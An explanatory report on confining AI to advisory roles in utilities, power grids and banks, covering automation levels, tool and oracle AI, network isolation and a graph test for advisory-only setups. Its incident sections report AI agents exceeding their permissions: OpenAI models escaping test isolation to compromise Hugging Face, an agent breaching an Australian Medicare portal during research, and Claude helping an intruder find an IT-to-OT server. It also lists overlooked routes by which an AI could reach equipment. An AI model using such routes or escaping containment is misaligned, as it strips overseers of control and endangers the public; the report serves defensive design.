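# Keeping AI in Advisory and Monitoring Roles in Public Utilities and Emergency Services

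## What it means to let an AI advise but not act

An advisory system is an AI that produces forecasts, alerts or recommendations for something else, usually a person, to act on. Water and power utilities, emergency dispatchers, hospitals and market supervisors already use AI in this way. Some people propose limiting it to monitoring, predicting and recommending, with people or much simpler machines keeping all control over equipment and orders. Actuation means changing the physical world directly, for example by opening a valve or tripping a breaker. Withholding actuation from an AI is a form of containment, which means limiting the harm the AI can cause, regardless of its aims or judgement.

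Chlorine dosing at a water plant is a simple example of how AI can advise without acting. Operators add chlorine to kill microbes, and they judge the dose by the free chlorine residual, the concentration left in the water once the chlorine has oxidised the contaminants. Small plants often have to estimate how much they need, according to *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment*, an article from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Operators at a wastewater plant in Wilmington, Delaware, also had to guess because laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so they had long dosed high to be safe. A predictive model now combines weather data with the plant's record of which doses worked, and sends operators eight recommendations a day, timed to their rounds. Operators accept or decline each one and make any changes to the plant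 themselves.

The Wilmington case comes from Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, which puts the expected saving at about $250,000 a year, or 20%. A plant in Pima County, Arizona, cut its use of disinfection chemicals by 49% while staying within its permit. Two engineers at the firm Jacobs wrote the article, one of them a lead in its digital business, so the figures come from people with a stake in the technology. Pima County's operators follow the chlorine recommendations nearly 100% of the time, while operators in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, at first followed advice on a different chemical only about 40% of the time (and still used 15% less of it). A rate near 100% could mean that operators check each figure and find it sound, or that they have stopped checking.

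### From monitoring to closed-loop control

Between an AI that only watches and one that runs the pump lie several arrangements that people easily confuse.

| Arrangement | What the AI does about the chlorine | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Displays the residual and raises an alarm if it drifts | Works out a dose and sets it |
| Advice | Recommends a dose | Decides, then enters a dose by hand |
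| Approval before action | Prepares a new dose and sends it to the pump if someone agrees | Answers yes or no |
| Supervision with a veto | Announces a new dose and applies it after a delay | Can stop the change before it happens |
| Closed-loop control | Measures, decides and adjusts, over and over | Watches, and may step in afterwards |

The usual way of ordering such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limit of the depths they could work at, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied jobs at those depths alone, so designers had to split the work between a person and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of automation at a time when many people thought of a system as either automated or not.

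In its familiar form the scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when the program's rules require it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Advice therefore covers levels 2 to 4, approval is level 5, the veto is level 6, and closed-loop control covers levels 7 to 10.

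The step from level 4 to level 5 is a large one for containment, though it looks slight to the operator because a person gives approval at both levels. At level 5 the AI is connected to the pump, so a fault or an intruder that gets past the approval prompt reaches the pump too. Level 4 doesn't require that connection. At level 6, the operator's silence counts as approval. If a bad recommendation arrives while the operator is on the telephone, a system that waits for approval leaves the dose unchanged, while a system with a veto applies the new one.

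This scale deals with decisions, so monitoring has no natural place on it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by separating four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The Wilmington model gathers the data, analyses them and picks a dose, leaving only the last function to a person. An "advisory-only" rule limits only the fourth function.

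Some critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick, though that was not the purpose of the 1978 report. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow researcher Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This doubt matters for advisory AI because a level shows only who has final authority. An operator who enters every recommended dose without checking it is still classed at level 4, despite having effectively given up the decision.

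Water plants now span most of the range from AI that only advises to AI that runs the plant. *Implementation of an environmental decision support system for controlling the pre-oxidation step* (Godo-Pla, Emiliano and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps operators at a full-scale drinking water plant choose a dose of permanganate, an oxidising chemical, but leaves the decision to them. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* (2026) covers the launch of RLTune, which adjusts dosing and pumping continuously while operators can take over by hand. In South Korea, the public water company K-water finished a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022, and its *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes the result as a plant that operates autonomously. Shin (2025), in slides on K-water's plants, explains that the software for the chlorine step predicts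 how long water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, and produces an injection rate.

According to a summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, people play a minimal part in chemical dosing at Hwaseong, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day with 25 employees. The summary lists preventing human error among the aims. This is a fair reason not to assume that the lower levels are always safer, because a person who can block a wrong dose can also block or mistype a right one.

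A plant may also start with an AI that only advises and later let it act. The Korean company SK ecoplant had an AI that only suggested to staff how to run its water treatment facilities and incinerators. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that the company announced the AI would from then on make and carry out decisions without operator intervention.

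### Tool AI and oracle AI

The idea has a separate history in AI safety, where the worry was about machines far more capable than a chlorine model. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that hoped to see a "Friendly" AI built, with goals safe for humanity. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, a system that takes actions to reach a goal.

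Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI, which he defined by comparing two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D, and they can use identical code to do it. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, covering what A is, what intermediate effects it would probably have, and which other actions also score well. In the chlorine case, D is the sensor record, P might be low cost within the permit limits for bacteria, and A is a dose.

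His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that such a program may misinterpret the question and rank a poor route first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, because neither of its steps is an instruction to make P high in the world. He thought an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, could run the same way and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

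Much depends on whether the first step, scoring options, can be separated from acting on them. Karnofsky pointed out that the two are separate in nearly all existing software, and he suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence itself works by scoring options before acting on any. He considered the objection that good scoring may require more data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool treats its data, D, as fixed and can recommend collecting more, with its reasons. At a water plant, the tool would display a suggestion to take an extra sample. Gwern Branwen later replied that people will have strong reasons to turn their tools into agents, in which case such an arrangement might not last.

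*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper considers a superintelligent oracle whose goals may be flawed, so it deals with ways to control it. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* lists some of these, including physical isolation, limiting questions to those that are safe to ask, and precautions against the oracle winning over the people who oversee it.

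A tool and an oracle can look the same from outside, since both produce only answers. On Karnofsky's account, an oracle has goals of its own, and its builders either trap it or design those goals so that it "wishes" to be helpful, whereas a tool has no goals, so there is nothing to trap. A chlorine model built from decision trees is clearly a tool in this sense. A large language model that advises an operator is harder to classify, because nobody wrote its scoring step as separate code that an engineer could read.

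In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, classified the tool under "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" rather than as a new category. Stuart Armstrong criticized the tool's second step in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He observed that the best plan for a hard problem will be a long series of technical actions without a plain label, perhaps just commands to type, and the reader will have to rely on the summary to know what they do. Somebody must then specify what makes a summary good, and if the measure is whether people approve of it, a misleading summary can score highest.

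Armstrong was assuming a superintelligent AI, and a commenter on his essay replied that Karnofsky probably meant something weaker and more transparent. This seems right, and the disagreement therefore depends on how well a reader can check what a tool displays, since that determines how safe the tool is. An experienced operator can compare a chlorine dose with yesterday's. But a plan for restoring power after a blackout may contain a long sequence of switching steps, so the operator depends much more on the explanation that comes with it. Whether an oracle could also manipulate its readers is a separate question.

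### Four dangers

People who want an AI contained fear different dangers. There are at least four, and the chlorine model can illustrate each.

The most ordinary problem with an AI's advice is that it can simply be mistaken. Researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere built a model that predicts the chlorine residual at a plant in Georgia. Newswise's *Innovative machine learning model for predicting chlorine levels in drinking water* reports a coefficient of determination of 0.937, meaning the model accounted for about 94% of the variation in the residual. That is a good fit, but some individual predictions will still be wrong. According to NSF, the team also found that such models can rely on correlations with no physical basis, which gives an operator little warning of when they will fail.

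Degraded performance is a different problem, in which a model that used to work well no longer does. The Georgia data covered a single year. Wildfires, droughts and floods can push a water system into what the thesis *AI/ML tools for early decision making in water system operations* calls new "states", in which treatment decisions become harder. A model trained on ordinary years may keep recommending ordinary doses in these states. A fouled sensor can also make the model's recommendations worse, even in normal conditions.

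An attacker may also control the recommendations by altering the model or the readings it receives. Finally, an AI might pursue aims its operators did not give it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a chlorine model does this. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were writing about this danger, which becomes relevant as utilities use more general and more capable systems as advisers.

A restriction can work against one threat and fail against another, so whether an AI is contained depends on the threat. If a plant gives its AI read-only access, an intruder who takes over the AI can't use it to control the pump. But read-only access doesn't stop an operator from reading the AI's honest mistake off the screen and typing it in. If the plant relies on the operator's review instead, an experienced operator will probably notice a tenfold overdose, whatever caused it. She is much less likely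 to notice a failed sensor if her own display draws on the same sensor, and an attacker who knows the usual range can keep false figures inside it. Testing the model against past records finds many honest errors, but an AI with aims of its own could do well on every test and behave differently afterwards.

### The argument for advisory-only roles

The case for stopping at advice rests on three premises:

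1. Serious physical harm needs actuation.
2. Operators can withhold actuation from an AI.
3. The person in between will stop harmful advice.

If all three hold, an AI that only advises cannot cause serious physical harm through any of the four dangers. This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove that the model is accurate, that its software is free of intruders or that its aims are good, all of which are hard to prove.

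The first two premises, though, establish only that harm must pass through a person, so the argument relies on the third for what that person does. The third is also the most demanding, since the person must have time to think, know enough to recognise bad advice, and be willing to overrule a system that is usually right. The first premise has to cover the AI's silence as well as its advice, because people may come to harm when the AI fails to raise an alarm and nobody else is watching, even though it has moved no valve. The second depends partly on engineering and partly on whether an organisation that can withhold control will keep doing so when handing it over would save money.

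The evidence for each premise follows, beginning with the engineering half of the second.

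## How an AI is kept away from the equipment

An AI can change a chlorine dose only if some chain of cables, software and people connects its output to the pump. Engineers who want the AI only to advise try to let it receive plant data while ensuring that its output can reach the plant's controls only through a person. This takes some care because manufacturers design most of the connecting equipment to both send and receive data, and because the plant bought the AI to use its output.

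### From the sensor to the AI and back

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe a plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control its equipment. The model sorts devices into levels by how close they are to the physical process, with office systems at the top. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives examples of what AI might do at each level.

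| Purdue level | For example, at a water plant | Uses of AI that the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, valves | Supplying data to train models or reveal deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | The small industrial computer that runs the pump | Compact pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory systems | The screens where operators watch and adjust the dose | Early warning of equipment faults |
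| 3: Site-wide supervisory systems | The historian, a database of past readings, and maintenance software | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office computers, planning and reporting | Language models and agents, and analysis of exported plant data |

Suppose the sensor measures 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre while the controller's setpoint, its target value, is 0.8. The controller speeds up the pump without using AI. It also sends the reading to the supervisory system, where an operator can see it, and the historian stores it. The plant then copies the reading to the business network, where an AI combines it with a weather forecast and recommends a setpoint of 0.9. An operator reads the recommendation, goes to the control screen and types in the new figure.

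Only the operator should carry the AI's output back down to the equipment. The simplest barrier at the top of the network is to give the AI a copy of the historian, the database that records readings from the equipment. If the AI overwrites a figure in the copy, the original is unchanged. A read-only account on the original gives less protection, because the same connection could carry a write command if an administrator set the permissions wrongly.

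The plant also has to get the copy out to the AI. In a "pull" system, the AI's server logs in to the historian whenever it needs data, so the firewall must always allow some traffic in from outside. In a "push" system, a computer inside the plant starts each transfer and accepts no requests. Push is safer, but over an ordinary network link the receiving computer still sends back confirmations, and a flaw in the sending software could let other traffic in with them.

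A one-way gateway uses hardware to prevent an AI outside the plant from sending commands through it to the equipment. A typical design has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a light detector on the other. No stolen password or software fault can make the detector transmit. However, the sending computer gets no confirmation that its data arrived, and nobody can use the link to query, update or repair anything inside the plant. If the AI needs an extra reading because a figure looks odd, it has to ask a person for one.

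The gateway doesn't help if the AI is already behind it. An AI at level 3 that recommends doses through the site's own systems shares a network with the machines that set them. The barrier there is separate credentials. The AI's account can read the historian and post to a display, but it can't log in to the control screens or the workstation engineers use to program the controllers. This barrier depends on software and on the people who administer it.

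Lower down, a controller that receives a setpoint of 0.9 generally has no way of knowing whether a person chose it. Many controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their program while it is in the "run" position, but operators still need to change setpoints, so the switch leaves that route open. What remains is physical. A hard-wired interlock might cut power to the dosing pump when water stops flowing past it, using a switch and a relay with no network connection. Engineers can also fit a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. (Independent safety systems can do much more than this, and they matter most when an AI has some control already.)

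An AI model inside the level 1 controller is a special case because no network barrier separates it from the pump. The model is advisory if its output goes to an alarm, but not if the output goes into the control logic.

### What the agencies advised in December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC worry that an AI's connection to a plant could become a permanent way in for attackers. They therefore encourage operators to push data out of the OT network, so that an AI can use it without standing access to that network. They prefer that operators export only the features or summaries the AI needs. For data that has to cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", which are intermediate stores that staff can inspect. They don't insist on gateway hardware, so a plant could follow this advice with software alone and get a weaker barrier.

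Exporting data protects the pump but makes the data somewhat less secret. The agencies point out that an attacker who finds a plant's operational data in one place can use it to plan a more targeted attack. They are most concerned about engineering records such as network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, because these stay useful to an attacker for years. Even short-lived readings of pressure or flow may persist in a model trained on them. A one-way gateway can't prevent this exposure because it is designed to let data out.

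The agencies recommend limiting "active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" because of safety and latency concerns. An AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. They also warn that when an AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a plant still lets an AI update its control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the equipment's state to decide when a person should step in.

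"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and the agencies evidently expect some plants to use AI for more than advice, which is why they pay attention to fallback. They want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and they ask operators to set thresholds in advance for switching back when the AI's outputs become too poor. They also want staff to know how to bypass or replace the AI, and emergency procedures to cover the new ways it can fail. Fallback would be fairly easy for the chlorine pump, because the ordinary controller can hold the last setpoint that an operator approved. It would be harder at a plant that has replaced its old control logic with a learned model, because that plant has nothing so simple to go back to.

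The agencies' firmest statement is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They warn that AI can make up plausible but false answers, and conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They mean physical safety, so the statement covers deciding whether to shut a valve before a tank overflows, but not deciding when to order more chlorine.

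The agencies' argument is about unintentional errors by the AI, not attackers or an AI with aims of its own. More reliable models would therefore weaken the argument without reducing those other dangers. The wording also doesn't make clear whether an LLM may give safety advice, even to an operator who always follows it and so decides in name only. The agencies do recognise a danger in such advice, since they list false information given to decision-makers as a possible cause of unsafe conditions, damaged equipment and halts in production.

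All of this guidance is voluntary, and it is written for owners who have not yet decided how to connect an AI. The agencies advise them to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Their example of good practice is a modest system that predicts equipment downtime. It has read-only access to plant data, a separate statistical check for odd predictions, and a log of all inputs and outputs. The agencies don't give owners a way to verify that an AI described as read-only cannot affect the equipment by some other means.

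### A test in the form of a graph

An AI has a purely advisory role if every route by which its output could change the equipment passes through a person who has to decide or through an independent check. One way to confirm this is to draw all of those routes.

This is a problem in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Draw a point for everything that can hold or pass on information, including the AI, servers, files, user accounts, people, controllers and pumps. Draw an arrow from X to Y wherever a change in X's output can change what Y does. Let *a* be the AI, *T* the set of equipment, and *C* the set of checkpoints, meaning the people who must decide and the independent checks. The condition is then:

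*Every path from* a *to any member of* T *contains at least one member of* C.

A computer can test this by deleting every checkpoint from the drawing, starting at *a*, and following the arrows until no new points turn up. If the search reaches a pump or a valve, the AI isn't merely advisory, and the path that led there is the one to close. The search is quick even for a large utility, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of points and arrows, but making an accurate drawing takes far longer.

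Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, gives the minimum number of checkpoints an owner needs. If no arrow leads directly from the AI to the equipment, the smallest number of points that block every route equals the largest number of routes of which no two share an intermediate point. A plant with four such routes needs at least four checkpoints. An owner who wants a single operator to approve everything must first remove or redirect routes until they all pass through that operator.

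An automatic check belongs in *C* only if the AI can't alter it. For example, if a program rejects any chlorine setpoint above 2 milligrams per litre but reads that limit from a file the AI can edit, the AI could raise the limit and then the dose. The remedy is to add the check's software, limits and sensor readings to *T* and run the search again. Even then, the drawing won't show whether a check tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, as a second copy of the same model would.

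The test also depends on where the operator sits on the path between the AI and the equipment. An arrangement counts as control if she is only notified after the dose has changed, or if she has a veto but her silence counts as approval. An arrangement can pass if she must approve each action beforehand and the software that requests her approval is out of the AI's reach. K-water's Hwaseong plant would quickly fail the test because its software runs the treatment process itself.

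### The forgotten routes at a water plant

In the chlorine example, the intended route is AI → display → operator → control screen → controller → pump. If the operator is removed, a search for a path from the AI to the pump stops at the display. A plant's network diagram may show only this route, but several others are easy to overlook.

Vendor remote access can give an AI a path to the equipment. A supplier might run the AI on its own servers and also maintain the plant's controllers over a remote connection. If the AI can reach the computer that handles maintenance, it has a path to the controllers that doesn't go through any plant employee. A one-way gateway on the data link doesn't block this path, because the maintenance connection is separate.

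Operators may not know that such a connection exists. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and suppliers may not disclose functions that connect to outside systems. The agencies advise owners to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features. They also want any new remote connection to go through the plant's existing buffer network or its jump host, a guarded computer that remote users must log in to first.

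Maintenance software is a less obvious way for an AI to affect equipment. An AI predicts that a pump's bearing will fail, the software turns the prediction into a work order, and a technician takes the pump out of service. The technician's job is to carry out the order, and she may not know that it came from a model's prediction. In a more automated plant, the software might switch to the standby pump as soon as the order opens, without anyone being involved. The agencies suggest putting an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, so that someone with the authority to refuse the work sees them first. One possible harm is that staff replace equipment too early, which is the stated risk in the agencies' fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead.

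Shared accounts can let an AI send commands to equipment without going through the operator. Some control rooms keep one account logged in for a whole shift. If the AI's software runs under that account, it has the operator's permissions, and the control system can't distinguish its commands from the operator's. The agencies ask for logs that record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine. These logs make an investigation easier, but only separate permissions prevent the AI from sending commands this way.

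Configuration files are probably the easiest route to miss, because a file doesn't look like a command. If the AI writes tomorrow's setpoints into a spreadsheet for the operator to review, and the supervisory system imports it at midnight whether or not anyone has opened it, the plant has accidentally built closed-loop control. Files of alarm limits are nearly as sensitive, because an AI that can edit them can stop an operator from hearing about a problem.

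A model file can carry an AI's influence in the same way. If a controller at level 1 contains a small trained model, somebody eventually retrains it elsewhere and sends down a new version. An engineer can approve the update, but she can't tell from the file how the model will behave, as she could with a setpoint. She has to rely on tests, which the agencies recommend starting on separate test equipment before moving towards the real plant.

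A plant could close all of these routes and still have an inaccurate drawing. Network documents show the connections that people meant to allow, but an attacker or a capable agent may find one that nobody intended. A second, more pessimistic drawing is therefore worth making, with an arrow wherever a cable, a radio link or a portable drive could carry data, regardless of passwords and firewall rules. A one-way gateway removes an arrow from this drawing. Many plants would probably fail this stricter test, but their owners would at least learn which software they are relying on.

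### How barriers fared in 2026

An attack on a Mexican water utility gives some idea of how well such a barrier holds up. The industrial security company Dragos examined the case at the request of another firm, Gambit Security, and describes it in *AI in the Breach*. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations with the help of commercial AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. In January, the attacker entered the office network of one of them, the municipal water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area.

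Within hours of gaining access to that network, Claude identified a server that linked the office systems to the plant's operational technology (OT). WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) notes that nobody had explicitly told it to look for OT. The attempt to get from there into the OT failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the control systems. As far as anyone can tell, then, the AI did not reach the utility's controls, but most of the 350 or more items that Dragos analysed were scripts used in the attack, and a successful entry might have left traces elsewhere.

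The attacker was using this AI as a tool, but it was working from the business network, where the December guidance would usually place a utility's own language model. The server it found allowed both monitoring and control of the equipment. In the pessimistic drawing, an arrow ran from the office network to the plant, and only access controls blocked that route, though they did keep the AI out. A one-way gateway at that point would have blocked the route without relying on access controls, but staff would have lost the ability to control equipment from the office side.

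Dragos concludes instead that firewalls and separated networks remain necessary but that utilities also need to detect intruders inside the OT network. As a security company, Dragos benefits commercially from this view, but the advice is reasonable for any plant whose barriers are made of software. Dragos also plays down the more alarming readings of the case, saying that current models give attackers no new techniques specific to industrial control and that their contribution was to save time and supply knowledge this attacker lacked.

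During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, which carries a Reuters report. The models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company, and reached systems at other organisations. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

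No pumps or breakers were involved, so the incident is weak evidence about plants with physical barriers. It is much more relevant to the drawing, because the people who set up the tests believed that no path led from the models to the internet, and the models found one. A utility that confines an advisory agent with software restrictions is relying on the same kind of belief, and its staff may have less experience of containing AI than OpenAI's staff.

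In an earlier case, on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data there. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

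OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient-level records, taken credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) describes the copied statistics as aggregates without personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Some of these findings come from OpenAI, the company responsible, but the government's statements are consistent with them.

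The agent wrote the test file to another organisation's server while doing a research task, which is about as close to pure advice as a task can be. Only an AI's permissions and connections can make it read-only, however harmless its purpose, and here the portal's defences failed to enforce those limits. A utility that asks an agent to "look into" last month's chlorine use should expect it to try whatever its connections allow.

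Nobody noticed the June breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. Information Age reports that the agency's staff opened the email the following afternoon. A delay of nearly three months may be tolerable when the result is a copied set of statistics, but reading a log weeks later does not protect anyone from a changed dose or an open valve.

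OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. Infobae reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this gave a much faster warning of another unauthorised access, which OpenAI reported to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. This is an improvement, but the alarm still alerted people after the model had got in.

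### Banks separate their agents

For banks, the closest equivalent to operating a valve is moving money. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that in November 2026 several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening the limits on their own agents in response to the OpenAI incidents. Four unnamed sources said that a number of banks were restricting what these agents could access, for example by separating them from "critical systems". The report doesn't identify those banks or systems, and it mentions no bank that had suffered such an incident itself.

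Several of the measures would close routes that a water plant can overlook. The banks are giving agents narrower credentials, isolating test environments from the systems that run daily business, and keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent can't steal a password or alter the evidence of its own actions. According to the fuller text in Hindustan Times, they are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credentials, which is the problem of the shared account. One source said that institutions need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it.

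One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from doing something unwanted. That is a good reason to prefer limits on access, although the source is a single anonymous person. The banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it had started. A kill switch helps only after somebody notices a problem, so it can't replace separating the AI from the equipment.

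IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Citi bars third-party AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or making transactions, but allows limited read-only access through certain approved providers. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account.

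The banks' own agents, by contrast, do more than advise, even though they are separated from critical systems. All the major US banks use them, in areas that include payments and transactions. Shutting one down can interrupt work the bank needs, and Hindustan Times reports that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

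## How much time there is for a person to decide: power grids and financial markets

A person can catch an AI's mistake or use its good advice only if she has time before the damage happens. Wilmington's operators get eight chlorine recommendations a day, usually hours apart. A power grid can collapse in little more than a minute, and a share price can fall to a penny about as quickly.

Advice comes in time only if:

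*detection + computation + reading + decision + execution < time until damage*

Detection lasts from the start of the trouble until the alarm, and computation is the time the AI takes to produce a recommendation. The operator then reads the recommendation, decides, and carries out the action, which includes waiting for the equipment to respond. Detection can take all the available time if the alarm software has failed, as it had at an Ohio utility before the North American blackout of 2003.

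A faster model shortens only the computation and perhaps the detection. A fuller explanation gives the operator a better chance of spotting an error but takes longer to read. Automatic equipment avoids this trade-off because it acts without waiting for a person to read and decide.

Grid operators call the latest moment at which they can choose an action the "Last Time To Decide". Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define it as the deadline minus the lead time of the action. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 12:08. If switching power onto other lines takes two minutes, the operator has until 12:06 to choose that option. If a power station needs seven minutes to lower its output, she has only until 12:01 to request it. She therefore has fewer options the longer she takes to decide, and the last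 one left may not be the best.

When an operator faces several problems at once, the order in which she handles them also matters. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a hypothetical operator who starts work at 7:00 with two forecast problems. One could arise around 9:00 and has three possible remedies. The other could arise around 8:30, and its only remedy must be applied beforehand, so she has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. An assistant that ranked the problems only by size could easily send her to the wrong one first.

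### A line overload leaves minutes

A power line that carries too much current heats up, expands and sags, and after a while its protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to lose any single element without overloading the rest.

On 4 July 2025 a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, and the overloads grew. A 220 kV line disconnected, followed by two remaining connection points, and the area they had supplied became an electrical island with far too little generation and collapsed immediately. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators (TSOs), the companies that run high-voltage grids, published these findings from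 the expert panel it set up to investigate in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) reports that the first disconnection occurred at 11:51:08 and the whole sequence lasted about eight minutes. The Czech operator's area lost about 28% of its consumption. The operator had restored all the affected substations by 14:09 and all the lost load by 17:35, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2025).

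An operator who began to respond when generation fell would have had roughly six minutes. Suppose the alarm reaches her in 10 seconds, software computes a remedy in a minute, she spends a minute reading it and two considering it, and the switching takes another minute. That adds up to five minutes and 10 seconds, which leaves about 50 seconds. A telephone call to a power station could use up all of that. Mussi and colleagues note that a decision may involve other control centres, field teams or neighbouring grid operators, so such calls are a normal part of the job.

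According to Mussi and colleagues, engineers currently look for solutions by hand, test them in a simulator and have little access to automated assistants. For one test grid, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper limit of 2^532 ways to connect the parts. The paper's demonstration assistant searches for switching actions once the grid becomes unsafe and shows the operator a ranked list. The operator can simulate each action before choosing, which makes the advice safer but uses some of the same six minutes.

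### GridOptions moves the decision to the evening before

Operators can avoid much of this time pressure by preparing the day before. TenneT, the Dutch TSO, built GridOptions for this purpose. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes it as the first decision-support tool of its kind in real TSO control rooms.

GridOptions recommends changes to the grid's topology, the pattern in which its parts connect. Lines meet at a substation on heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. If an operator opens the coupler, the substation splits into two electrical points and the flow of power over the lines changes. Switching is much cheaper than redispatch, in which the TSO pays some power stations to produce less and others to produce more.

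The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where new solar parks have strained the lines. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain that it takes in a model of the grid, the lines' security limits, and a forecast of generation and consumption for each time step of the next day. It then works as follows:

1. It calculates the power flows for every topology within its scope at every time step, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any one element. For speed it uses the "DC approximation", a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage changes.
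2. It keeps the topologies that stay within limits for the longest, so that operators won't have to switch often.
3. It draws the day as a graph in which each point is a topology at a particular time, and each arrow has a cost for switching and for heavily loaded lines. The cheapest path through the graph is a plan for the day. Repeating the search with different weights on the costs gives many different plans.
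4. It groups similar plans, selects about 20 to 30, and checks these with the full simulator that TenneT uses in normal operation.

The operator sees a table of plans that shows, for each time step, the heaviest loading on any line, the number of substations she would have to change and the number of open couplers. She can open the detailed results for any plan, and she may have information that wasn't available to the software when it made its calculations. She chooses the plan and does the switching herself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) therefore classes GridOptions as AI assistance under full human control, and notes that the tool still needs measures of its own uncertainty and reliability.

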